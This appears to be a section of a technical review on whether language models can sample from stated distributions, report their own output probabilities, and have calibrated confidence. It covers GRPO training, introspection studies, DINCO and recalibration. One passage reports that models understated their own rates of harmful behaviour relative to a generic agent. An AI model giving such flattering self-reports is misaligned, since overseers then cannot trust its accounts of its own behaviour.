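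The survey results are better evidence of knowledge, and Jang and colleagues checked whether describing the distribution is more accurate than simulating people only on questions where the model's knowledge is good. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were worst, their mean distance was 0.339, still below the 0.494 for simulated people. Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods were essentially uncorrelated. Pew publishes its results, so some of the descriptions may be recalled from published figures. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify a description of a new population in advance.

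### Verbalized Sampling

In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues introduced *Verbalized Sampling*, a way to get more varied replies by asking a model to describe a distribution. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of a single joke. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model gives the first joke a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25, and a program then draws one joke according to the probabilities. The format resembles Jhang's five weighted estimates, but the items are alternative replies rather than estimates of the same quantity.

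The 0.35 could be how often the model would tell that joke if asked for only one, or how common the joke is in human writing. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, report that the original evaluation dealt mainly with variety and with distributions the model already holds, such as frequencies in its pretraining text. The only target distribution set by instruction was a fair die. Even a match with pretraining frequencies wouldn't show that a joke listed at 0.35 makes up 35% of the model's ordinary replies.

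On Jang and colleagues' survey questions, Verbalized Sampling was about as accurate as their own request for percentages, with distances of 0.23 and 0.22 respectively. Asking for probabilities may add little variety beyond what a request for many answers produces. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possibilities with Verbalized Sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89.3% and 92.4%.

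The method also fails when a model can't write out the distribution. Arabi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, on standard statistical distributions. It named the distribution and its parameters correctly for at least 90% of targets in five of six families. But when it listed outcomes with their probabilities, the median distance from the target was 0.71. Repeating that a geometric distribution has a success probability of 0.551 is much easier than working out that its first three outcomes have probabilities 0.551, 0.247 and 0.111.

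### Training a model to sample what it states

Since prompts and temperature start from the wrong token probabilities, Arabi and colleagues changed the probabilities themselves with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO fits the problem because it already draws a group of replies to each prompt. It makes replies that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

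The natural score, the distance between the whole group and the target, is the same for every reply in the group. Subtracting the group's average therefore leaves a remainder of zero for each reply, and the model learns nothing, however bad the group was. Arabi and colleagues tried splitting the draws into four subgroups and comparing their scores. This gave nonzero remainders, but on most of the training targets the median error ended where it began, at 0.55.

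Their solution scores each draw by how far its outcome falls short of the target among the *other* draws. If draw *i* has outcome *x*, the target probability of *x* is *q*(*x*), and the share of the other draws with that outcome is *p̂*₋ᵢ(*x*), the reward is

$$A_i=2\bigl(q(x)-\hat p_{-i}(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of ten draws contains nine As and one B. For each A, eight of the other nine draws are also A, so the reward is 2(0.7 − 0.889) = −0.38. For the B, none of the other draws is B, so the reward is 2(0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Subtracting the group average of −0.28 gives −0.10 for each A and 0.88 for the B, so training makes B more probable and A less probable.

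If the draw itself were included, its outcome would count as slightly too common just for having appeared, and the correction for this would be biased towards fewer distinct outcomes. On average, an outcome's share of the other draws equals the model's probability for it. The expected update, before GRPO subtracts the average, therefore moves in the direction that most steeply reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target. Subtracting the average adds a small bias, which shifts the best attainable distribution by at most 0.016 with groups of 64.

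The reward's size is needed as well as its sign. If the reward depended only on whether an outcome was too rare or too common, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 would earn a positive expected reward until its probability reached about 0.011. This is because, in a group of 64 samples, even one other appearance puts the outcome far above its target, so the sign depends only on whether the outcome appears among the other samples.

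For a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave heads a token probability of 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. Changing the sampling temperature could not have fixed the original error, because the model gave the less likely side the higher probability. Training reduced the total variation distance from 0.673 to 0.036, but the probability of heads is still about eight times the correct value.

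Arabi and colleagues also tested 100 targets from five families that the model had not seen in training. They report *excess* distance, which is the measured distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws.

| Method, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Median excess distance | MMLU accuracy | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
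| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each draw | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training with the reward removed about a third of the error on unfamiliar families, compared with 79% on most of the training targets, so the model learned something general, but much of the improvement didn't transfer. Supervised training did nearly as well on sampling but severely weakened other abilities. Its settings may explain some of that damage, since it used a learning rate five times as high and had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

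The results were better on opinion questions and on draws from urns of coloured balls. Training on such prompts removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on new prompts. Training removed 56% to 69% when the prompts did not state the probabilities and the model had to infer them. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points in this experiment.

Arabi and colleagues trained only this small model, which still gave varied answers in many cases. A fully collapsed model would be harder to train this way. If all 64 draws are A, they receive the same reward, so subtracting the average again leaves zero. With a logit gap of 14, B would appear in about one group in 19,000, but a main training run used only 2,400 groups across all its prompts. Such a model would have to learn from prompts where its answers still vary, or start with examples of the missing outcomes.

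## Whether a model can read its own output distribution

It would be easier to ask a model once how often it would answer Canberra than to run it 100 times and count. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that even Gemini 3.0 Pro fails to sample from a stated target distribution, but a model with this failure could still report its own lopsided frequencies correctly.

### Why an accurate report is not enough

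A model's report of its probabilities and the output it describes come from different prompts. "What is the capital of Australia?" produces a distribution over cities, while "How often would you answer Canberra?" produces a distribution over numbers. No run has access to the answers from other runs, and the token probabilities never appear in the text.

For a reported probability to reflect the output distribution, the model must either reuse probabilities from an earlier computation or compute them again under the new prompt. In principle, it can do either. If the answer is already in the conversation, the model can draw on the internal states it computed while writing it. Otherwise, it could use the question in the new prompt to work out what it would say. The recomputed probabilities may differ from the original ones, though, because token scores change with the text around an answer.

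An accurate report doesn't prove that the model did either of these things. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model that had read about this mistake might guess that language models make it 40% of the time. Another model with similar training could make the same guess about the first one and be just as accurate.

*Privileged access* is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with similar knowledge lacks. To test for it, a researcher measures what model A does and asks both A and another model, B, to predict it. A has privileged access only if it predicts more accurately than B. For a fair comparison, B must know as much about the subject and about A as A could have learned from the outside.

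The debate over whether language models can read their own output distributions began with *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own replies, such as their second character. They trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour to predict the same properties. In tests with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, the first model predicted its own replies better than the second did. This advantage appeared only on simple tasks that resembled those in training.

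Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could get this result by simulating its own reply internally and reading off the second character. They do not count such simulation as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. Simulation would be enough for reported probabilities, since a user only needs the number to be right.

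*Would this change your answer?* (2026) later used the same design and found no advantage for models judging their own behaviour. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and claims about the other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own.

### Controlling for similarity

Two models given the same evidence can still differ in how well they predict a model's answers. Suppose each model predicts every model's answers, including its own, by answering the questions itself. Two models that agree on 70% of questions will then predict each other with 70% accuracy and themselves with 100%. The 30-point difference shows only that a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models.

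Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models of widely varying similarity. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random seed of their training. The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference within a pair is the difference in log probability that it gives to the two strings:

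$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

The researchers then asked the model to compare the two sentences, using eight wordings of the question, such as which was better English. The possible replies were "1" and "2". They measured the stated preference as the difference in log probability between those replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences. This method involves no sampling, so run-to-run variation can't explain a mismatch.

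Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but Cohen's kappa, which measures their agreement beyond chance, was surprisingly low at around 0.25. For example, if each method were right on 90% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. A model's answers about language are therefore a poor guide to which strings it assigns higher probability, even when both the answers and the probabilities are mostly correct.

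To look for privileged access, Song and colleagues took the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. They correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences, based on string probabilities, of every model, including itself. They measured the similarity of two models by the correlation between their direct preferences. A model's stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than those of other models. The adjusted correlations for unrelated models and for members of the same family were 0.05 higher than the same-model baseline.

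In a second experiment, models had to judge which of two words better continued a text, with 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Nonsense has no right answer that could make all the models agree, so a self-advantage would be easier to detect there. No self-advantage appeared, even among models with more than 70 billion parameters.

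The control is limited because a model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, so the expected fit at that point depends on other pairs of very similar models. The closest pairs, which differed only in random seed, were all OLMo 2 base models, which have not been trained to follow requests. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently.

The control may also be stricter than a user of reported probabilities needs. If a model computed its output distribution afresh whenever someone asked, a near-copy would compute almost the same distribution and predict the model almost as well. The test would then show no privileged access, even though the reports were accurate. The evidence against accurate reports here is the weak correlation between stated and direct preferences, which never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar experiment, even when both came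 from the same model.

The amount of computation the observer may use also matters. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than any process available to a third party that needs the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that infers its settings from its own text to a patient who reports a fever after reading a thermometer, which anyone else could have read.

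In their experiment, four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and said whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models. This is weak evidence about output distributions. The sampling program applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the setting was never part of the model's computation.

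### Predicting words and decisions

The main opposing evidence comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which tests models including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B on a set of four tasks called Introspect-Bench. The model must predict a particular word of its own reply, predict the probabilities it will give to two options in an ethical dilemma, identify which version of a prompt produced one of its replies, or guess a secret word from clues it wrote earlier. For most of these predictions, the model isn't allowed to reason in writing, so it can't draft the reply and copy from it.

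The researchers also had models make these predictions about one another. On average, a model's predictions about itself were better than other models' predictions about it (*p* = 0.021). The advantage held across models of quite different overall ability.

This comparison does not meet Song and colleagues' standard, because it averages over the other models without adjusting for their similarity to the target. The suite contains three OpenAI models and three Google ones, so the average mixes closely related models with unrelated ones. If predictors rely on what they would do themselves, the average should fall below the self-prediction score even without privileged access.

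The choice of dilemmas probably widens the gap. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most sharply. This stops a model from succeeding by giving the conventional answer, but it also selects cases where another model's opinion poorly predicts the target's.

For each of these dilemmas, the researchers collected three sets of probabilities from GPT-5.2: those it wrote after reasoning, those it wrote immediately, and those it wrote when asked to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned probabilities than the immediate ones were. So the model could partly predict the effect of reasoning it had not yet done.

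However, the prediction is scored against the probability the model reports after reasoning, which may differ from how often it chooses each option. If a model always writes 60% for option A after reasoning but chooses A in every run, a prediction of 60% gets a perfect score but is 40 percentage points from the model's behaviour. Asking for a prediction may also just make the model answer more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that the request spread Qwen3 32B's attention over more of the text, which they suspect leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. Asking the model what another capable model would conclude might have the same effect, but they did not test this.

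*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests this without self-reports. A model sees a multiple-choice question it answered earlier, with its answer removed, and a prompt saying that the answer was wrong and asking for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it answered before. Several recent models changed their answers more often than when the prompt merely claimed that the first answer had been lost. In the four models that expose token probabilities, the new answer was the original second choice in 44% to 73% of changed cases, depending on the model and question set, compared with 33% for a random pick among the three remaining options.

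This is roughly what one would expect if the model computed its preferences again and skipped the top one. But the report argues that most of the models may have used another strategy, and two of the four also became more random in the game. Even a model that succeeded completely would need only the order of the options, not their probabilities.

### Summarising the answers in words

A model could also describe its output distribution in a sentence, such as "probably Canberra, but possibly Sydney". Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, devised a score called SelfReflect for such summaries. They sample 50 answers to a question, then draw a further answer and hide one of its words. A second model, the judge, has to fill in the word twice, once with the summary in front of it and once with the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the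 answers, the judge's two sets of probabilities should match:

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{E}\bigl[W\bigl(P_J(w\mid\text{summary}),\,P_J(w\mid\text{50 answers})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here *w* is the hidden word, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Take the answer "The capital is Sydney" with the last word hidden. A judge given only the summary "Canberra" will give Sydney little probability, while a judge given the 50 answers will give it more. A summary therefore scores badly if it leaves out Sydney or makes Sydney sound as likely as Canberra.

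The score seems to work. It was higher for a complete summary than for one with some possibilities missing in 94.2% of cases, and it matched the majority of human raters nearly as often as individual raters matched each other. It was less reliable on proportions, where a summary that gave relative likelihoods in words scored higher than a bare list of the same options 74% of the time.

Kirchhof and colleagues used it on 16 instruction-tuned models and four reasoning models, with 3,000 factual questions. The table shows five of the instruction-tuned models. Scores are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

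| Model | Questions where all sampled answers agree | Ordinary answer | Summary on request | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Models asked to summarise all the possibilities usually did no better than when they gave an ordinary answer, which contains only one. Of the 16 instruction-tuned models, only two had a better rounded score when asked for a summary, and three did when they reasoned first. All four reasoning models did worse with a summary than with an ordinary answer.

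When a model always gives the same answer, its ordinary answer is a perfect summary of its outputs, which makes that answer a stronger baseline than it looks. The requested summaries were often worse in these cases. On 36% of all questions, Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers agreed, but the summary it gave after reasoning listed several options, including answers that seemed possible but that it would not give.

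The prompt may partly explain this result. A request for all possible answers could mean the answers that might be correct or the answers the model might give, so a list of plausible capitals is a reasonable reply. The researchers tried to optimise their prompts, but the result is better evidence of how models respond to this kind of request than of a lack of information in the models.

Summaries of 20 sampled answers beat the ordinary answer for 19 of the 20 models and tied with it for the smallest model. Sampling runs the process that the summary has to describe, and the frequencies appear in the prompt as text, so the model only has to read and condense them. This doesn't require privileged access. People shown sampled answers from Qwen2.5 72B wrote summaries that scored 90, against 88 for the model's own on the same questions. By Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition, this is another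 thermometer. The method raises the average generation time from 1.6 seconds for a single answer to 4.5 seconds, but it works with models that can't report their output distribution directly.

### Predicting frequencies

Asking for a frequency directly makes the target clearer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes a task in which a model reads a prompt and states how often its reply would have some feature if it answered many times. In one failure shown in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for a programming problem would call a function from a given list, but only one of five sampled programs did. Five samples are few, but if the true rate were 92%, one or none would do so in only about one in 5,000 sets of five.

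The explanation that came with the 92% describes a certain function as the idiomatic choice for such problems, which is a fact about programmers in general rather than about the model itself. The researchers picked this example to illustrate an error, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Across their tasks, models did somewhat better than a rule that ignores the individual question. Reinforcement learning improved the predictions further in three families of open models, but models predicting themselves had no consistent advantage.

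Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for the same reliance on general knowledge by changing whom the question was about. They measured how often 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed particular behaviours in nine tests. One test measured how often a model gave up a right answer in each school subject when the user objected. They then showed the model the exact test questions and asked it to predict the rates.

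| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models, averaged | 0.53 |

The third row slightly overstates how well the other models predict, because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model at a time, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Nearly all of what the models got right therefore applied to AI assistants in general.

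When shown the test questions, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 9 points lower than those of a generic agent. Correlations alone would not reveal this bias.

### What the internal states contain

A model might represent something internally but fail to report it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for this without asking the models about themselves. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly. For each of these models, one probe read that model's state and others read the states of different models given the same question.

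On the full test sets, probes that read the target model's own state had no reliable advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were too alike for an advantage to show. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would fail usually meant the other would too. The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

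On these questions, the target's own state predicted its correctness better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but it gave no advantage in mathematics. The advantage on factual questions grew from the early to the later layers of the network, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to recall a fact. Whether a model can solve a maths problem seems to depend more on the problem, which any model can read.

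The advantage is real but very small. The headline figure is that the model's own state closes about 5% of the gap between the best rival's AUROC and a perfect score. When the larger Qwen3 32B was added as a rival, Gemma's own state improved AUROC on trivia by 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap. The best rival must therefore have scored about 0.50, which is chance level, and Gemma's own state about 0.53, only slightly better.

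The selection of questions may also exaggerate the gap. On every question where the two models' results differ, any part of the rival's state that reflects the rival's own success predicts the opposite of the target's result. The gap on these questions therefore combines how well the target's state predicts the target's result with how badly the rival's state mispredicts it. Over all questions, the gap mostly disappears.

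### Which findings conflict

The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, but the studies often measure different things. Ashuach and colleagues' probes predict whether an answer will be right, not how often the model would give it. The probes are also classifiers that the researchers trained separately from the model, and the signal they extract may not affect the number the model writes. Ashuach and colleagues' positive result for facts is therefore compatible with Song and colleagues' negative one.

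Blandfort and Pawar's rates also differ from an output distribution because they measure a model's tendency to give in to users across a whole subject, which exists only over many conversations. A model produces its next-word probabilities in a single computation. It could have good access to those probabilities and none to the tendency, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest.

The real disagreement is over whether a model predicts its own outputs better than an equally informed outsider. Introspect-Bench found an advantage and Song and colleagues did not, which could be because Introspect-Bench did not control for similarity between models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also lacks this control. It found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those models are stronger, but a closely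 related model might explain the answers just as well.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests an explanation that fits most of these results: models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, which doesn't require a mechanism for inspecting their own processing. Song and colleagues' similarity effect would then describe how self-prediction works. A user who wants to know how often a model says Canberra wouldn't need the model to inspect its own processing, provided its predictions were accurate. But the experiments that measured accuracy give little reason to rely on those predictions, so twenty sampled answers are a better source.

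## Averaging, normalising and recalibrating reported probabilities

The general remedies for errors in reported probabilities address different parts of the error. Averaging several reports reduces the error that varies between them but leaves the bias. Normalising removes inflation that an answer shares with the alternative answers. Recalibrating removes bias but needs questions with known answers. Written reasoning and further training change the probabilities the model reports, rather than adjusting them afterwards.

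### Averaging over wordings

Suppose a model's reports are 15 points too high on average and vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. Leaving aside variation between runs, one report has a mean squared error of 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325. The average of nine independent wordings has

$$0.15^2+\frac{0.10^2}{9}=0.0225+0.0011=0.0236$$

Nine calls remove 27% of the error and a million would remove 31%, because the bias contributes 0.0225 either way.

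Averaging similar wordings reduces the error less. If all nine are paraphrases of "How confident are you?", any effect of that phrase appears in every report, so averaging doesn't remove it. If this shared effect makes up 60% of the wording variance, the error is 0.0225 + 0.006 + 0.004/9 = 0.0289, compared with 0.0258 for three unrelated wordings. The request for a confidence is the part most worth varying, since in tests by Xia and colleagues, rewording it changed the reports much more than rewording the instruction to answer.

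Averaging repeated answers to one prompt removes only the error that varies between attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) averaged o4-mini's probabilities over up to 32 attempts at hard science questions, and the variance of the averages fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But much of a model's error on a question is usually the same in every attempt. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between errors when models made rough numerical estimates. At those levels, averaging can remove at most 5% to 30% of the error variance. These figures are only a guide for reported probabilities, because the models were estimating other quantities.

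Averaging can lower ECE by reducing noise, even though it leaves the mean report unchanged. When reports are noisy, some of the highest are high only by chance, so they overstate accuracy the most. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) averaged the confidence of robot-control models over 20 rephrasings of each instruction, and calibration error fell in all three groups of tasks. The gain is small if the reports hardly vary. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's confidence over several assessments of the same answer, but the Brier score improved only modestly because the assessments already agreed on most questions. Jhang found that five estimates requested in one reply depend on one another and can even increase the error, so they are no substitute for separate calls.

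### Normalising over rival answers

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital, 60% that Sydney is, and 30% that Melbourne is, when asked about each city in a separate call. Only one of these claims can be true, but the confidences add up to 180%. Dividing each by 1.8 gives 50%, 33% and 17%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, built a method called DINCO on this idea. The model answers the question and then generates rival answers. If the researcher has access to token probabilities, they search them for the most probable alternatives; otherwise they ask the model to list some. The model then rates each rival in a separate call, because in a single reply it could make the numbers add up to 100%, which would hide the incoherence that DINCO is meant to measure.

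Some rivals aren't really rivals. "Canberra, ACT" doesn't contradict "Canberra", and counting it at 90% would cut the normalised confidence from 50% to 33%. A small second model therefore judges which answers contradict or imply one another. If *f*(*c*) is the confidence in answer *c*, and *c*₀ is the original answer, the normalised confidence is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\Bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_c f(c)\,u(c)\,k(c)\Bigr)}$$

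The weight *k* is near 0 for a rival that doesn't contradict the original answer. The weight *u* is about one half for each of two rivals that mean the same thing.

DINCO then averages this number with the agreement among sampled answers. If three of five further samples also give Canberra, four of the six answers agree, so the final confidence is (0.50 + 0.67)/2 = 58%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because they carry different information. The answer Qwen3 8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

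The divisor is never below 1, so normalising can lower a confidence but not raise it. It also doesn't correct a firm misconception. If a model gives Sydney 95% and every other city almost nothing, its confidences already sum to about 100%, so normalising barely changes them. The method assumes that inflation multiplies all the confidences by the same factor. If underlying confidences of 60%, 30% and 10% each rise by 20 points instead, they become 80%, 50% and 30%, and dividing by their sum of 1.6 gives the leading answer 50% instead of 60%.

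The table gives results for versions of DINCO that use written percentages. The first column averages results from four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the two commercial models, the first row uses P(True) instead of a written percentage.

| ECE / AUROC | Four small models, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.62 |
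| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.21 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.75 |
| Normalised confidence | 0.19 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.61 | 0.21 / 0.60 |
| DINCO | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.08 / 0.70 |

DINCO had the lowest ECE in every column, but simple agreement was better at separating right answers from wrong ones for the commercial models. For someone who can only see a model's text, DINCO is therefore the better choice for a number to read as a probability, while agreement is better for deciding which answers to check. With access to token probabilities, DINCO's AUROC for GPT-4.1 rose to 0.79 and its ECE fell to 0.09.

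Agreement between sampled answers helps predict errors even with few samples. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts and used disagreement among the answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made too few errors for a precise estimate.

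DINCO uses ten calls per question, five for rivals and five for samples, plus the second model. On Qwen3 8B, even agreement among 100 samples didn't match DINCO's calibration. Leaving out the second model's weights raised DINCO's ECE from 0.097 to 0.130, and that of normalised confidence alone from 0.171 to 0.358. DINCO also works on longer text, cutting the ECE of Qwen3 8B's written percentages from 0.327 to 0.045 on single claims from generated biographies.

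### Recalibrating on held-out questions

In Dai and Wang's experiment, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, so a user could read its 95% as 85%. Recalibration makes this kind of correction for every reported value. A researcher asks the model questions with known answers, fits a map from reported confidence to observed accuracy, and applies the map to new reports.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes the usual maps. Histogram binning sorts the answers by confidence into equal-sized groups and replaces each confidence with its group's accuracy. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as confidence rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

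$$\hat c=\sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b\bigr)$$

Here logit(*c*) = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and σ converts the result back into a probability. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.1, a report of 95% becomes 70% and a report of 80% becomes 33%. Temperature scaling is the same formula with *b* fixed at 0.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted all four maps on half of a model's stated confidences and tested them on the other half.

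| ECE on the test half | Before | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling worked well throughout, but histogram binning made the MMLU reports worse. Temperature scaling can move a report towards 50% but never past it, so if a model always reports more than 50% and is right only 22% of the time, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.28.

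Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested recalibration on 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, using 200 questions for each fit. Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and question set, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.343 to 0.055. Only Qwen2.5 14B on science questions got worse, and its ECE was already low, at 0.023.

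These low figures don't mean that the reports had become informative. Platt scaling kept the answers in the same order, so AUROC was unchanged, at 0.47 to 0.66. Mapping each reported number to a new one also can't separate answers that share a number. If half of a model's replies are 95%, half of the recalibrated replies will also be identical. Isotonic regression made this worse by merging an average of 20 distinct values into about five, and in the worst cases into one. Accuracy is also hard to estimate for rarely used values. If the model wrote 60% only four times in the held-out set, the observed accuracy for those answers can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

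A recalibration map is also specific to the setting in which the researcher fitted it. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on science questions, which hardly changes the reports, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which changes them drastically. Shen also chose confidence cutoffs that kept the error rate below 20% on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. There, the error rate exceeded 20% for all five models, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

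A new model version can also cause the opposite error, where the recalibration map understates accuracy. Shen found that typical stated confidence barely changed with model size while accuracy rose. Qwen2.5 7B answered 69% of TruthfulQA questions correctly and the 14B model 78%, so a map fitted to the smaller model would understate the larger model's accuracy by about nine points if both stated the same confidence.

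There is less evidence on whether a recalibration map still works after the prompt changes. Shen reworded the prompt for three models and used recalibration to bring their ECE back to 0.09 or less. This shows that recalibration works for both prompts, but not that the same map works for both. Kim and Kang's token scores needed a separate correction for each scoring context. Fitting a new map is safest after any change to the request, including switching to a 0–20 scale or presenting the answer as the user's.

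Two hundred questions are enough to reduce expected calibration error (ECE), but rarely enough to guarantee a low error rate. Shen calculated which models could answer alone when their probability was above some cutoff, with 95% confidence that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations qualified, and none did when the limit was 10%.

### Reasoning before reporting

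Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether written reasoning improves stated confidence. They asked a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to answer 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before each answer. If it was about to stop early, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They compared stated confidence with the semantic entropy of ten short answers, which together use about as many tokens as a 200-token passage of reasoning.

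| AUROC (accuracy) | No reasoning | 200 tokens of reasoning | Ten short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.56 (39%) | 0.72 (55%) | 0.88 (37%) |
| Factual questions | 0.66 (51%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.89 (47%) |
| Mathematics | 0.59 (27%) | 0.73 (56%) | 0.86 (25%) |

The factual questions are the clearest test because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, so the higher AUROC must come from better confidence reports. In mathematics, reasoning also changed the answers, so the two AUROC figures describe different sets of errors. With longer reasoning, the AUROC over all questions rose above 0.8, but mean confidence in wrong answers fell only to about 80%, which is still badly overconfident.

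Podolak and Verma argue that reasoning makes the model write down alternative answers, much as repeated sampling does, and that the confidence it reports summarises how varied they are. In their view, the model has no stored confidence to report. To test this, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini, which listed the candidate answers in it and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. The uncertainty of these predictions identified DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

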